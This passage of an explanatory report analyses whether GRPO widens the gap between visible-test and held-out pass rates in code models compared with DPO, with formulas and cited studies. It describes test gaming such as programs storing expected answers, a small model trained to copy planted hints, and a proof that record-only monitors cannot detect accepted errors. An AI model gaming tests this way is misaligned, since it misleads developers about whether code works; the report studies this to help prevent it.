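# Does reinforcement learning widen the gap between visible-test and held-out performance in code models, compared with preference-based fine-tuning?

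## What are visible tests, held-out tests, GRPO and DPO?

A code model is a language model that writes programs from descriptions in ordinary language. After its general training, developers usually train it further, and they can check the programs it writes by running automated tests. Two kinds of methods use the test results for this further training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes programs, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to write programs like those that scored well. In preference-based fine-tuning, the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used reinforcement learning method, and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a widely used preference-based method.

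Both methods depend on imperfect tests. A program can pass every test used in training and still not do what the task required. If that happens often enough, models score higher on the training tests than on stronger tests that the developers held out. Whether reinforcement learning widens this gap more than preference training does is partly an empirical question, but it also depends on which quantity one measures, and several are easy to confuse.

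### Unit tests as a sample of the specification

A specification fixes what a program should do for every permitted input. A unit test checks one case by running the program on a chosen input and comparing the output with the expected one. A function that takes two lists of numbers has unlimited possible inputs, and a suite of ten tests checks ten of them. Passing the suite is therefore evidence from a sample of the function's behavior. A proof covering all inputs would be better, but *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) points out that formal verification is already hard in narrow domains and that nobody has a general verifier for arbitrary problems.

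They give an example from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming tasks. One task requires a function that returns the common elements of two lists, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program found the common elements and sorted them, but its last line converted the result to a set, which doesn't preserve order in Python. The program still passed HumanEval's own tests because the small numbers in them happened to come back in order. It failed when both lists were [6, 8, 1] because the order was lost.

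To find such cases in bulk, Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus, which has ChatGPT propose difficult inputs, mutates these into many more, and compares each program's output with a reference solution's. The extended benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764.1 tests per task, up from 9.6 in HumanEval. Across 26 language models, the stronger tests lowered pass@k by up to 19.3–28.9%, depending on k.

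The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. Evaluators estimate it by sampling n programs, counting the c that pass, and computing

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

If 4 of 16 samples pass, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is about 73%. Below, "pass rate" means pass@1, which is the share of programs that pass.

A program that passes the visible tests but does not meet the specification is an *accepted error*. Some accepted errors are *honest bugs*, which are real attempts at the task that contain a fault, like the set conversion above. Others come from *test gaming*, which means passing the tests by a route that ignores the specification. For the same task, a function could check whether its input is one of the lists in the tests and, if so, return the stored answer. In code, *reward hacking* (gaining reward without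 doing the intended task) takes the form of test gaming. Programs with honest bugs and programs that game the tests both pass the visible tests, so those results can't be used to distinguish them.

### Reward tests, readable tests and new problems

*Visible tests* are tests whose results shape training, or tests that the model can read. A test can determine the reward while its text stays hidden, in which case the model learns about it only through the scores of the many programs it writes. A test printed in the task description, or stored in a file that the model can open, is more exposed, because the model can copy the expected answer from it on the first attempt, without any training on that test. It can therefore matter which kind of visibility a study involved.

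*Held-out tests* are stronger tests of the same task that the model never sees and that play no part in training. They differ from held-out *problems*, which are new tasks with their own tests. For instance, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained models on 880 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks that grows over time, and evaluated them on 175 problems added later. That is the right design for finding out whether a skill carries over to new tasks, but it does not by itself measure the test gap, which requires two test suites of different strength on the same task. The tests for the new problems may be as weak as those for the old ones, in which case a model that has learned to write careless programs could still do well.

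*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) combines the two precautions. It uses MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with an average of 3.1 tests each, and MBPP+, for which the EvalPlus project generated 105.4 extra tests per task. Zhang kept 128 MBPP tasks out of training and scored every model's programs for them with the extra tests. A high score means more in this setup because the problems are new and the tests are hard to pass by luck.

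### The test gap and the accepted-error share

The *test gap* is the pass rate of all sampled programs on the visible tests minus their pass rate on the held-out tests, in percentage points. The *accepted-error share* is the number of accepted errors divided by the number of programs that pass the visible tests.

A simple relation connects them under two conditions. Suppose that every program that passes the held-out tests also passes the visible ones, and that the held-out tests are accurate, so that a program passes them exactly when it meets the specification. Then the programs that pass the visible tests fall into two groups: those that also pass the held-out tests, and the accepted errors. Subtracting the held-out pass rate removes the first group and leaves the second:

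$$\text{test gap} = \text{visible pass rate} \times \text{accepted-error share}.$$

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, a mathematical study of training on imperfect checks, use the same product. They write p for the probability that the checker accepts an answer and q for the wrong share among accepted answers, so that pq is the probability of an accepted error. (They call every accepted error a "hack", honest bugs included.)

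Suppose training raises a model's visible-test pass rate from 50% to 90% while its accepted-error share stays at 10%. The gap grows from 5 points (0.50 × 0.10) to 9 points (0.90 × 0.10), but the held-out pass rate also rises, from 45% to 81%, and a program that passes the visible tests is as likely as before to pass the held-out tests. A much better model can therefore have a wider gap. Even if the accepted-error share had fallen to 6%, the gap would have widened slightly, to 5.4 points.

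Even if training does not corrupt the model, the accepted-error share can change as the model improves. Suppose the tests accept 5% of wrong programs, whoever wrote them. This 5% is the *false-positive rate*, which papers on faulty checkers often report. A model that is right 10% of the time then produces 4.5 accepted errors per hundred programs, which is 31% of the accepted programs. A model that is right 80% of the time produces one, or just over 1% of the accepted programs, so the gap shrinks from 4.5 points to 1. Converting between the false-positive rate and the accepted-error share requires knowing how often the model is right.

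Both conditions can fail in practice. The first fails when some programs pass the held-out tests but fail the visible ones. These programs raise the held-out pass rate, so the measured gap understates the share of accepted errors. Suppose that out of 100 programs, 60 pass the visible tests, 6 of those fail the held-out tests, and 4 others pass only the held-out tests. The measured gap is 60 minus 58, or 2 points, although 6 of the 100 programs are accepted errors. This can happen with Zhang's scoring because he ran the extra tests alone, and on 313 of 378 MBPP tasks the original and extra tests have no test in common. The official EvalPlus score requires a program to pass both sets, so it always meets the first condition.

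Accuracy is the harder condition to meet. During training on the original MBPP tests, one of Zhang's models earned reward for 2,821 programs that failed the extra tests. He audited all of them and found that only 47.57% were wrong (the interval, 36.4% to 60.5%, is wide because the cases cluster by task). Many of the others failed because the extra tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the task did not allow, required one of several reasonable conventions, or ran out of time. Stronger tests can therefore be wrong too, and a share computed from two suites is an estimate that may be off by a factor of two. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of such errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite a case in which repair tests written by language models were defective 61.9% of the time and rejected the reference solution.

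The formula also applies only to single programs. With pass@k for k above 1, one correct program among the k can hide several wrong ones that were accepted, so dividing the gap between two pass@10 scores does not give the share.

### How GRPO turns test results into training

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to imitate example answers by raising the probability of each word in them. It is the usual starting point for both GRPO and DPO. GRPO is a successor to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, then judges each answer against that estimate. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO to avoid training this second network, which is typically about as large as the model being trained. GRPO instead judges each answer against the average score of several answers to the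 same question.

A training step on code goes as follows. The current model writes a group of G programs for one task. The visible tests run on each program i and yield a reward r_i, commonly 1 if it passes all of them and 0 otherwise. (Some developers use the fraction of tests passed. Except where stated, the all-or-nothing version is meant here.) GRPO then converts each reward into an *advantage*:

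$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here r̄ is the mean of the G rewards in the group, and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. Training makes every token (word or piece of a word) of that program more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. GRPO limits the size of each step by clipping. Once the new model's probability for a token has moved a set proportion away from the old model's in the favoured direction, moving it further does not increase the training objective.

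In an example group of eight programs, two are correct, one is an accepted error and five fail. The rewards are three ones and five zeros, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.484, so each accepted program receives (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about +1.29. (This uses the population standard deviation. The sample form, which divides by seven instead of eight, gives +1.21.) The last column shows the result if the tests had caught the error.

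| Programs | Number | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if the tests caught the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1 | +1.29 | +1.73 |
| Accepted error | 1 | 1 | +1.29 | −0.58 |
| Failure | 5 | 0 | −0.77 | −0.58 |

GRPO reinforces the accepted error as much as the correct programs. Accepting the error also raises the group's average reward, which lowers the correct programs' advantage from +1.73 to +1.29. Gupta and Joshi make the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. If all eight programs pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. Two common variants differ in these details but still reinforce whatever the verifier accepts. DAPO filters out groups with uniform rewards, and Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation.

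The original method also has a term that keeps the model near its starting point, as measured by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. To compute the divergence, one samples answers from the trained model, divides each answer's probability under the trained model by its probability under the starting model, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero if the two models are identical and grows as the trained model gives higher probability to answers that were unlikely under the starting model. Shao and colleagues subtracted this divergence from the objective with a weight of 0.04. The term is optional, and both Zhang and Li and colleagues trained their code models without it.

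### How DPO turns test results into training

DPO starts from the same trade-off between reward and KL divergence and reaches a training rule that needs no reward during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive it in three moves. The model that strikes the best balance between high reward and low divergence has a known form: it takes each answer's probability under the starting model, multiplies it by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β the weight on the divergence, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turning this equation around expresses the reward of an answer through the ratio of its probabilities under the two models, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Finally, they put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula in which the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only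 on the difference between their rewards. The unknown term cancels, and what remains is the DPO loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(\log \rho_w - \log \rho_l)\bigr)$$

This is the loss on one pair of answers to the same prompt, here a programming task. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs in the dataset. The subscripts w and l (for "win" and "lose") mark the preferred and rejected answers. For each answer, ρ is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, divided by the answer's probability under the *reference model*, normally a frozen copy of the starting model. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. A larger β corresponds to a stronger constraint to stay close to the reference model.

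When training starts, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss on every pair is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred program and halves that of the rejected one, the quantity inside σ becomes 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69), or about 0.14, and the loss falls to about 0.63. Pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly get more weight in the update than pairs it ranks correctly.

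Rafailov and colleagues had human judgements in mind, but test results can also supply the pairs. The developers sample several programs per task from the starting model, run the visible tests, and pair a program that passed with one that failed. The same eight programs as before, three that passed and five that failed, give 15 possible pairs. In ten of them the preferred program is correct, and in five it is the accepted error. No pair sets the accepted error against a correct program, because both passed, so DPO on these data can't distinguish them any better than GRPO can.

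The ideal solution gives some reason to take the constant-share example seriously. If all passing programs have reward 1, the factor exp(r/β) is the same for each of them, so on any one task their proportions relative to each other, including those of accepted errors, stay as they were in the starting model. Real training may not reach that solution, and the share of accepted errors can grow along the way.

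### What differs when GRPO and DPO differ

If a model trained with GRPO and another trained with DPO have different gaps between visible-test and held-out performance, that doesn't by itself show that the choice between reinforcement learning and preference training caused the difference, because the two methods usually differ in at least three ways.

One difference between GRPO and DPO is the loss. GRPO compares each program with the others in its group. DPO compares two programs with each other, and its formula also includes a comparison with a reference model, which GRPO can run without.

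GRPO and DPO also differ in when their training data is produced. GRPO is normally *online*: the model keeps writing new programs during training, and the tests score them. DPO in its basic form is *offline*, with a dataset that is complete before training begins. This matters even when the loss is the same. Shao and colleagues compared two versions of a simpler method, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers. One version drew the answers from the starting model, the other from the current model. On two mathematics benchmarks they performed alike early in training, but later the online version did clearly better. GRPO did better still in the same paper, but it also used a learned reward model instead of a simple check of the answer, so that comparison changes both the training method and the reward. For DPO, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*,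 found that results depend heavily on how far the preference data is from what the model itself writes. Repeatedly rebuilding the preference pairs from the current model's answers removes this difference between GRPO and DPO. This is called *online DPO*, or *iterative DPO* if the rebuilding happens in a few large rounds.

The remaining difference is the amount of training. An online run can keep generating new training data for as long as it continues. Li and colleagues made 768 updates, each with 64 problems and 16 programs per problem, for a total of about 786,000 programs. An offline DPO run has only the pairs it began with, and developers often stop it much sooner. By the gap formula, this difference in training could change the gap even if the loss and the freshness of the data had no effect. If a long GRPO run reaches a visible pass rate of 90% and a short DPO run reaches 70%, and both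 have an accepted-error share of 10%, their gaps are 9 and 7 points. The GRPO model has the wider gap, but we can't tell from those two numbers whether the DPO model would have reached the same gap with more training.

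## Why might the two methods treat weak tests differently?

The ideal DPO solution leaves the accepted-error share on a task unchanged, but actual training can change it. Moya and colleagues calculated the direction of this change for simple models trained with reinforcement learning. A parallel calculation for DPO, given below, suggests that the two losses change the share in the same direction at first, and that much of the later difference comes from where each method gets its programs.

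### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya and colleagues classify every answer to a prompt as correct, an accepted error, or rejected. They assume that the checker stays the same throughout training and never rejects a correct answer, so training changes the probabilities of answers but not which group they belong to. G, H and N are the probabilities that the model gives a correct answer, an accepted error and a rejected answer, respectively. (G no longer means the size of a GRPO group.) The acceptance rate is J = G + H, the accepted-error share is q = H/J, and the test gap under these assumptions is H.

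They treat training as *gradient flow*, in which the model's parameters move continuously in the direction that raises J fastest, without any sampling noise. J can then never fall, but G can. Since G = J(1 − q), its rate of change (a dot means "rate of change") is

$$\dot G = (1-q)\,\dot J - J\,\dot q.$$

The first term is the correctness gained because more answers pass, and the second is the correctness lost because a larger share of the passing answers are wrong. Reward rises while correctness falls exactly when the second term is larger. Suppose acceptance is 60% and the accepted-error share is 20%. Raising acceptance by one percentage point then adds 0.8 points of correctness, so correctness falls only if the accepted-error share rises by more than 1.33 points (0.60 × 1.33 = 0.8).

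What makes the share grow? Let s_G be the gradient of log G, which is the direction in parameter space that raises the probability of correct answers fastest, and define s_H and s_N in the same way for the other two groups. Moya and colleagues show that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{H}{G} = J(1-J)\Bigl[(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2\Bigr].$$

The share grows if the bracket is positive and shrinks if it is negative. They call the second term *hack bias*. It is never negative, and it comes from the accepted errors that the model already produces, which contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share. The first term, *correctness-to-hack leakage*, can have either sign. It is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct ones. As a made-up example, suppose most rejected programs are long and contain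 a mistake, correct programs are shorter, and programs that just list the expected answers are shorter still. Training that makes programs shorter would then help the correct programs, but it would help the ones that list the answers more.

Moya and colleagues tested this in a small simulation with eight prompts and 48 possible answers to each, which let them compute every gradient exactly. Acceptance began at two thirds, and leakage was negative, which means it worked against the errors. With a starting error share of 10%, correctness rose throughout the run. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. They then kept the share at 30% and changed only the features of the rejected answers, which moved the initial leakage from −1 to +1 in one case and to −3 in another. Correctness fell early with +1 and did not fall with −3. So under the same tests, correctness can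 fall in one model but not in another with the same pass rate and error share, depending on the features of their rejected answers.

### An experiment with a language model

Real training uses sampled answers and finite steps, so Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, with GRPO. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, using a table in the prompt, and write out all twelve. The checker compared only the last two digits with the right answer. Every prompt also contained a hint, a twelve-digit string with the correct last pair but an incorrect beginning. The model could therefore pass the check by copying the hint instead of doing the task.

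Before GRPO, the model was fine-tuned on demonstrations, of which 30% were correct solutions, 30% copied hints and 40% rejected answers. GRPO then ran for 20 rounds, each with two prompts and eight answers per prompt, for a total of 320 answers. On test prompts, which combined familiar tables and inputs in new ways, acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%, widening the test gap from 39 points to 97. These figures are averages over five random seeds, and acceptance rose and correctness fell in all five runs. With a second mixture of 40% correct solutions, 40% copied hints and 20% rejected answers, acceptance ended at 98.8% and correctness at 0.5%.

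The conditions favoured the shortcut. The researchers had taught it to the model and put it in every prompt, and accepted wrong answers already outnumbered correct ones (39.1% to 30.5%) when GRPO began. The experiment shows that ordinary GRPO can nearly eliminate a skill within 320 answers while its reward goes up, but it doesn't show how often code training starts from such a state. The researchers also didn't run a DPO model, so we can't tell from this result whether preference training would have done any better.

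### Why training records cannot reveal the errors

A developer watching the GRPO run would have seen acceptance rise to 99%. Moya and colleagues prove that no method of inspecting the training records is guaranteed to expose the problem if the records contain only prompts, answers, test results and quantities computed from them, such as gradients.

The proof compares two hypothetical worlds, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are wrong. The same model is trained in both, with the same checker and random numbers. Every answer, reward and update is then identical, because nothing in training depends on which accepted answers are correct. Any monitor that uses only this training record must therefore raise an alarm in both worlds or in neither, and is wrong in one of them. Even if we know that some accepted answers are wrong, we can't tell which ones from the record,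 because it would stay the same if the labels "correct" and "wrong" were swapped on all accepted answers. For the same reason, no adjustment based on the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. The argument doesn't depend on anything specific to GRPO, and it also applies to DPO when the preference pairs come from the same test results.

This limit applies to what can be guaranteed from the record alone. A person who reads the programs and knows the specification has more information, and can often spot a lookup table at once. Assumptions about the checker can help too. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) rescales rewards using known error rates. With artificial noise that rewarded 10% of wrong answers and withheld reward from 20% of correct ones, this brought GRPO's results on six mathematics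 benchmarks close to those with clean rewards. But the method assumes that errors are random. Under the same assumption in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), GRPO keeps moving towards correct answers as long as the false-positive and false-negative rates add up to less than one. Errors in test suites are usually not random, because the same faulty program passes every time it is run. The model can therefore learn to produce that program, and rescaling the reward for passing can't distinguish it from a correct one.

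Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted answers for correctness. From the audits, their method estimates which parameter change would make accepted errors more likely. It removes the part of that change that would alter acceptance, then updates the model in the opposite direction. Correctness on the digit task reached 97.2% when every accepted answer was audited (about 293 per run) and 95.2% when a quarter were (about 72). Skipping the removal step gave slightly higher final scores but slower early progress. For code, developers could use stronger tests as the audit, but they would then need another set to measure the test gap.

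### Three answers under policy gradient

The smallest case for comparing the two methods has one prompt and three possible answers, one from each group. The model gives each answer a number called a logit, and the *softmax* function turns the three logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Training follows the exact gradient of the acceptance rate, known as the *policy gradient*. Ignoring clipping and sampling noise, dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes the speed of training on a single prompt but not the path it follows.

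The gradient raises the logit of the correct answer at rate G(1 − J) and that of the accepted error at rate H(1 − J). Both earn the same reward, but the model samples the more common one more often and therefore reinforces it more often. Subtracting one rate from the other gives the formula that Moya and colleagues report:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{H}{G} = (1-J)(H-G).$$

When G = 0.30 and H = 0.10, the rate is 0.6 × (−0.2) = −0.12, so accepted errors become less common relative to correct answers. If the two values are swapped, the rate is +0.12 and accepted errors become relatively more common. In both cases, the more common kind of passing answer increases its lead, but more and more slowly as rejected answers run out.

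In the first case, solving the equations for the whole run (this report's own calculation) shows the error share falling steadily, from 25% at the start to 11% when acceptance reaches 90% and 4% when it reaches 99%. The test gap starts at 10 points, widens to about 12.5 when acceptance is near 69%, returns to 10 when acceptance is 90%, and ends near 4. Compared with the start of training, the gap would therefore look wider if measured halfway through and narrower if measured at the end, even though accepted programs became more likely to be correct throughout.

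The second case shows the opposite pattern. Correctness rises from 10% to about 12.5%, then falls to 4%, while the share of errors among accepted answers climbs from 75% to 96%. At first, the correct answer and the accepted error both gain probability as the rejected answer loses it. Once the rejected answer has little probability left, the accepted error grows at the expense of the correct answer, so correctness falls without any change in the tests.

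A KL penalty makes training converge to the starting ratio of errors to correct answers, but it may constrain the model little before then. Moya and colleagues show that under gradient flow the divergence can't exceed (1 − starting acceptance) divided by the penalty's weight, and that H can't change by more than the square root of half the divergence. With a starting acceptance of 40% and a weight of 0.04, the divergence can reach 15, and the limit on the change in H is 2.7. H is a probability and can't change by more than 1 anyway, so this limit doesn't constrain it.

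### The same answers under DPO

The corresponding calculation for DPO is the author's own. Suppose the pairs come from the starting model's answers, as before, with accepted and rejected ones matched at random. Let q₀ be the accepted-error share at that moment. A fraction 1 − q₀ of the pairs then prefers the correct answer, and a fraction q₀ prefers the accepted error. The *margin* of a pair is the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss, so it is 0 when training begins and grows as the model learns to favour the preferred answer. Writing m_G and m_H for the margins of the two kinds of pair, gradient descent on the loss gives

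$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{H}{G} = \beta\bigl[q_0\,\sigma(-m_H) - (1-q_0)\,\sigma(-m_G)\bigr].$$

At the start, both margins are 0 and both values of σ are one half, so the rate is (β/2)(2q₀ − 1). This is positive exactly when H is larger than G, the same condition as under policy gradient. DPO therefore has no built-in preference for either the correct answer or the error in this example.

The two methods diverge after the first step. Under policy gradient, the current model determines how often each kind of passing answer appears, so a small lead grows. Under DPO on fixed pairs, q₀ keeps its value from when the data was collected. DPO's updates also weaken as the margins grow. The factor σ(−m) is 0.50 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.02 at a margin of 4. The more common kind of preferred answer gains margin faster, so its updates weaken first. With β = 0.1 this second effect is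 small, because acceptance has already reached 99% by the time the factors fall to about 0.4. The table gives the accepted-error share at equal acceptance rates.

| Acceptance rate | Policy gradient, from 25% | Fixed-pair DPO, from 25% | Policy gradient, from 75% | Fixed-pair DPO, from 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 25% | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 11% | 13% | 89% | 87% |
| 99% | 4% | 7% | 96% | 93% |

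Policy gradient moves the share of correct answers among accepted answers further than DPO does, in whichever direction it was already going. The reinforcement-learning model therefore ends with fewer errors among its accepted answers than the DPO model when correct answers are in the majority, and with more when errors are. These differences are modest, and smaller than the effect of training either model from 90% to 99% acceptance.

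Online DPO removes even this difference if the current model also becomes the new reference each time the developers rebuild the pairs. The current share q then replaces q₀, and the margins go back to 0. The three logits move in the same proportions as under policy gradient, so the first and third columns of results also apply to this form of online DPO.

Part of this holds for real networks. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with all-or-nothing rewards, a GRPO step on one prompt equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards times the difference between the average log-probability gradients of passing and failing answers. The first DPO step has the same direction when averaged over all pairs of a passing and a failing answer from the same group. This assumes a version of GRPO that does not divide by answer length. *When Right Meets Wrong*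 (2026) similarly rewrites GRPO as a contrast over all such pairs. The directions can differ across several prompts, because the two methods weight prompts differently. Groups in which every answer gets the same reward also become common late in training, and GRPO learns nothing from them. With groups of eight, all the answers pass in 43% of groups when the tests accept 90% of answers, and in 92% when they accept 99%.

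The rule that the majority wins does not hold for real networks. In the three-answer model, each answer has its own logit, which fixes the leakage at −1 and the hack bias at 2q, so the bracket changes sign at a share of one half. A neural network uses the same parameters for all its answers, so an update that makes one program more likely also changes the probability of others, including programs for other tasks. In the simulation by Moya and colleagues, where answers shared parameters, a share of 30% was enough for errors to increase. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes related work on DPO by Moya and others, which traces a model's reliance on irrelevant features to two sources, an average bias towards those features and their correlation with the features that matter. This resembles the split into bias and leakage.

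Even with separate logits, correct programs can lose ground to a less common error if their probability is spread across many variants. Suppose one accepted error has a probability of 10%, and thirty different correct programs have 1% each. Policy gradient reinforces each program in proportion to its own probability, so the error's logit grows ten times as fast as that of any correct program, and the log ratio of errors to correct answers rises at 0.6 × (0.10 − 0.01) = 0.054. This too is the author's calculation, and the first DPO step has the same sign. Whether this situation arises in code models is an empirical question. Correct programs can differ in many details, and programs that list the expected outputs may differ less, but a network doesn't learn each variant separately.

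### Answers that the dataset leaves out

Another weakness of DPO is that it can raise the probability of programs that appear in no preference pair. The DPO loss depends only on how the probability of the preferred answer changes relative to that of the rejected one. Suppose the preferred program falls from 30% to 15% and the rejected one from 60% to 6%. The loss goes down (from 0.69 to 0.62 with β = 0.1), although the model now writes the preferred program half as often. The combined probability of all other programs rises from 10% to 79%, and the data contains no test results for any of them.

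Xu and colleagues express this as a theorem about two sets of models. The first contains every model that can result from fitting a reward model to a preference dataset and then maximising the learned reward with PPO under a KL penalty. The second contains every model that minimises the DPO loss on the same dataset. The theorem states that the second set contains every model in the first, and others as well.

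The first half follows from the correspondence between reward functions and models that DPO is derived from. The DPO loss of the best model for a reward function equals the loss of that reward function in reward-model training. A best-fitting reward therefore leads to a model that also minimises the DPO loss. So if PPO can exploit a mistake in the learned reward, DPO can arrive at the same bad model, even though it has no separate reward to exploit.

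Xu and colleagues give a counter-example for the second half. The reference model gives each of two answers 50% of the time and never gives a third. The dataset has a single pair, in which the first answer is preferred to the second. Any model that never gives the second answer minimises the DPO loss, including one that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time. PPO can't end there, because the KL penalty rules out any answer the reference model never gives. Xu and colleagues then tested whether DPO drifts like this in practice, using small networks, eight prompts and eight possible answers. For one answer missing from the preference data, DPO raised the probability from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept the probabilities of the unsupported answers low.

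Two things limit what follows for code. The theorem concerns which models minimise the loss, and a training run that starts at the reference model and stops early may never get near the strange ones. And the PPO in the theorem works with a learned reward, whereas a developer with a test suite can run the tests on any program the model writes. In a GRPO run, any new kind of program that the model begins to write meets the tests in the next round, and the result moves its probability up or down. In fixed-pair DPO nobody runs the new program, so no test result corrects or rewards it. (Xu and colleagues also compared the methods on programming contests, which is a matter for the comparisons later.)

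### Why fresh answers often help

Online training has often beaten offline training even when both start from the same human preferences, which is hard to explain. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) points out that a reward model fitted to a preference dataset can't contain more information about the preferences than the dataset does, and that sampling from the language model adds none. The paper proves that under ideal conditions, when reward models and language models can express the same preferences, two-stage online training and DPO have the same solutions.

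In its experiments, online DPO still did better than offline DPO. Language models were trained to summarise posts, and GPT-4o compared their summaries with ones written by people. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, offline DPO won 49.7% of comparisons, and 52.2% with twice the training. Online DPO from the same starting model won 56.1%, with as many updates as the shorter offline run. Both used the DPO loss, but the online version sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with a reward model fitted to the original preferences, and paired the top summary with the bottom one.

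*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* favours the explanation that online training does better because checking is often easier than generating. A model that judges summaries can be simpler than one that writes good ones, and a simpler function takes less data to learn. Online training first learns the judging model, then searches only among writing models that are best according to some simple judge. Offline training has to pick a writing model directly from a much larger set. If this is right, the advantage should disappear when checking is as hard as generating, and the paper tests that in two ways. With two-word summaries, where writing is hardly more complex than judging, online DPO won 23.2% of comparisons and offline DPO 21.9%. The other test scored summaries by their word overlap with a hidden human summary, so a perfect judge would have to know the hidden text and could generate the best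 summary by copying it. Online training brought no gain there either (0.352 against 0.354 for offline training).

Code with automated tests fits this account in that running ten tests is far easier than writing the program. It differs in that the developers already have the checker and don't need to learn it from a dataset, and each new program they run gives a result that the old data did not contain. The argument that sampling adds no information therefore doesn't apply, and online training has more to gain than in the summarisation experiments. It also carries more risk. A search restricted to programs that score best on a simple checker includes every program that passes all ten tests, even one that only stores the ten answers. If the tests are weak enough, gaming them is easier than solving the task, and online training is efficient at finding that shortcut too.

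### Predictions for code models

First, fresh sampling should matter more than the loss. If fixed-pair DPO, online DPO and GRPO are all trained on the same visible tests and compared at equal visible pass rates, the accepted-error shares of the two online methods should be closer to each other than to fixed-pair DPO's. The online shares need not be higher, and they should be lower if correct programs have the early lead and leakage is not strongly positive.

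Some evidence from mathematics supports the resemblance between online DPO and GRPO. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on problems with checkable answers. The starting model solved 47.4% of the Math500 benchmark, and offline DPO reached 53.7%. Online DPO and GRPO both ended between 58% and 59%, as did a version of DPO that drew its answers from a copy of the model refreshed only once every 100 updates. This suggests that the samples have to be reasonably fresh but not new at every step. Lanchantin and colleagues measured accuracy with a dependable answer checker. Two methods with equal accuracy there could still differ in how they exploit a weak test suite, so the prediction about accepted errors remains open.

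The two methods should also differ on shortcuts that are rare at the start. Suppose a model writes a program that games the tests once in 10,000 attempts. An offline dataset with eight programs for each of 880 problems has 7,040 programs, and there is about an even chance that none of them contains the shortcut. In that case, DPO has no example of it to reinforce. A GRPO run of 786,000 programs, like the one by Li and colleagues, would be expected to produce it about 79 times even if training never made it more common. GRPO also reinforces such a program strongly when the other attempts fail. If it is the only one of 16 to pass, its advantage is +3.87, compared with +1.29 for each passing program when three of eight pass. Reinforcement learning should therefore discover test gaming mainly on problems that the model can't yet solve. Adding a few examples of the shortcut to the offline pairs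 should remove part of DPO's protection.

That protection applies only to reinforcement of the shortcut itself. Fixed-pair DPO may still make untested programs more likely, and the effect on the test gap depends on which tests those programs pass. If they fail both the visible and held-out tests, both pass rates fall and the gap need not widen. If they pass only the visible tests, the gap widens even though no training pair rewarded them. Researchers can distinguish these cases by running both test suites on the DPO model's new programs and checking which ones resemble anything in the training pairs.

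## How do scores on weak and strong benchmark tests change after training?

Two widely used benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, each have a weak and a strong test suite for the same problems. Papers that report both scores before and after training therefore show how the gap between them changes on ordinary programming tasks with no planted shortcuts. One preference-training paper reports both scores for four models, but several reinforcement learning papers report only one of the two.

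### Two scores for one program

HumanEval+ covers all 164 HumanEval tasks, and MBPP+ covers 378 tasks from MBPP, which *MemReward* (2026) describes as 974 crowd-sourced problems for entry-level programmers. A program that passes the original tests counts towards the HumanEval or MBPP score, and one that also passes the added tests counts towards the "Plus" score. The difference between the two scores is the percentage of tasks on which the model's program passed the original tests but failed an added one, as the set-conversion program described earlier did.

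This difference, called the *benchmark gap* below, is not quite the same as the test gap, because the developers trained their models on other problems. The original HumanEval and MBPP tests are weak, but they did not shape the training. The benchmark gap can show whether training made a model more careless about unusual inputs, but it would miss gaming that works only on the training tests, such as memorizing their answers.

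Evaluators often use greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token and so produces one program per task. Each task then accounts for 0.61 percentage points of the HumanEval score or 0.26 of the MBPP score, so small changes in the gap reflect the results of only a few programs.

### Scores before and after training

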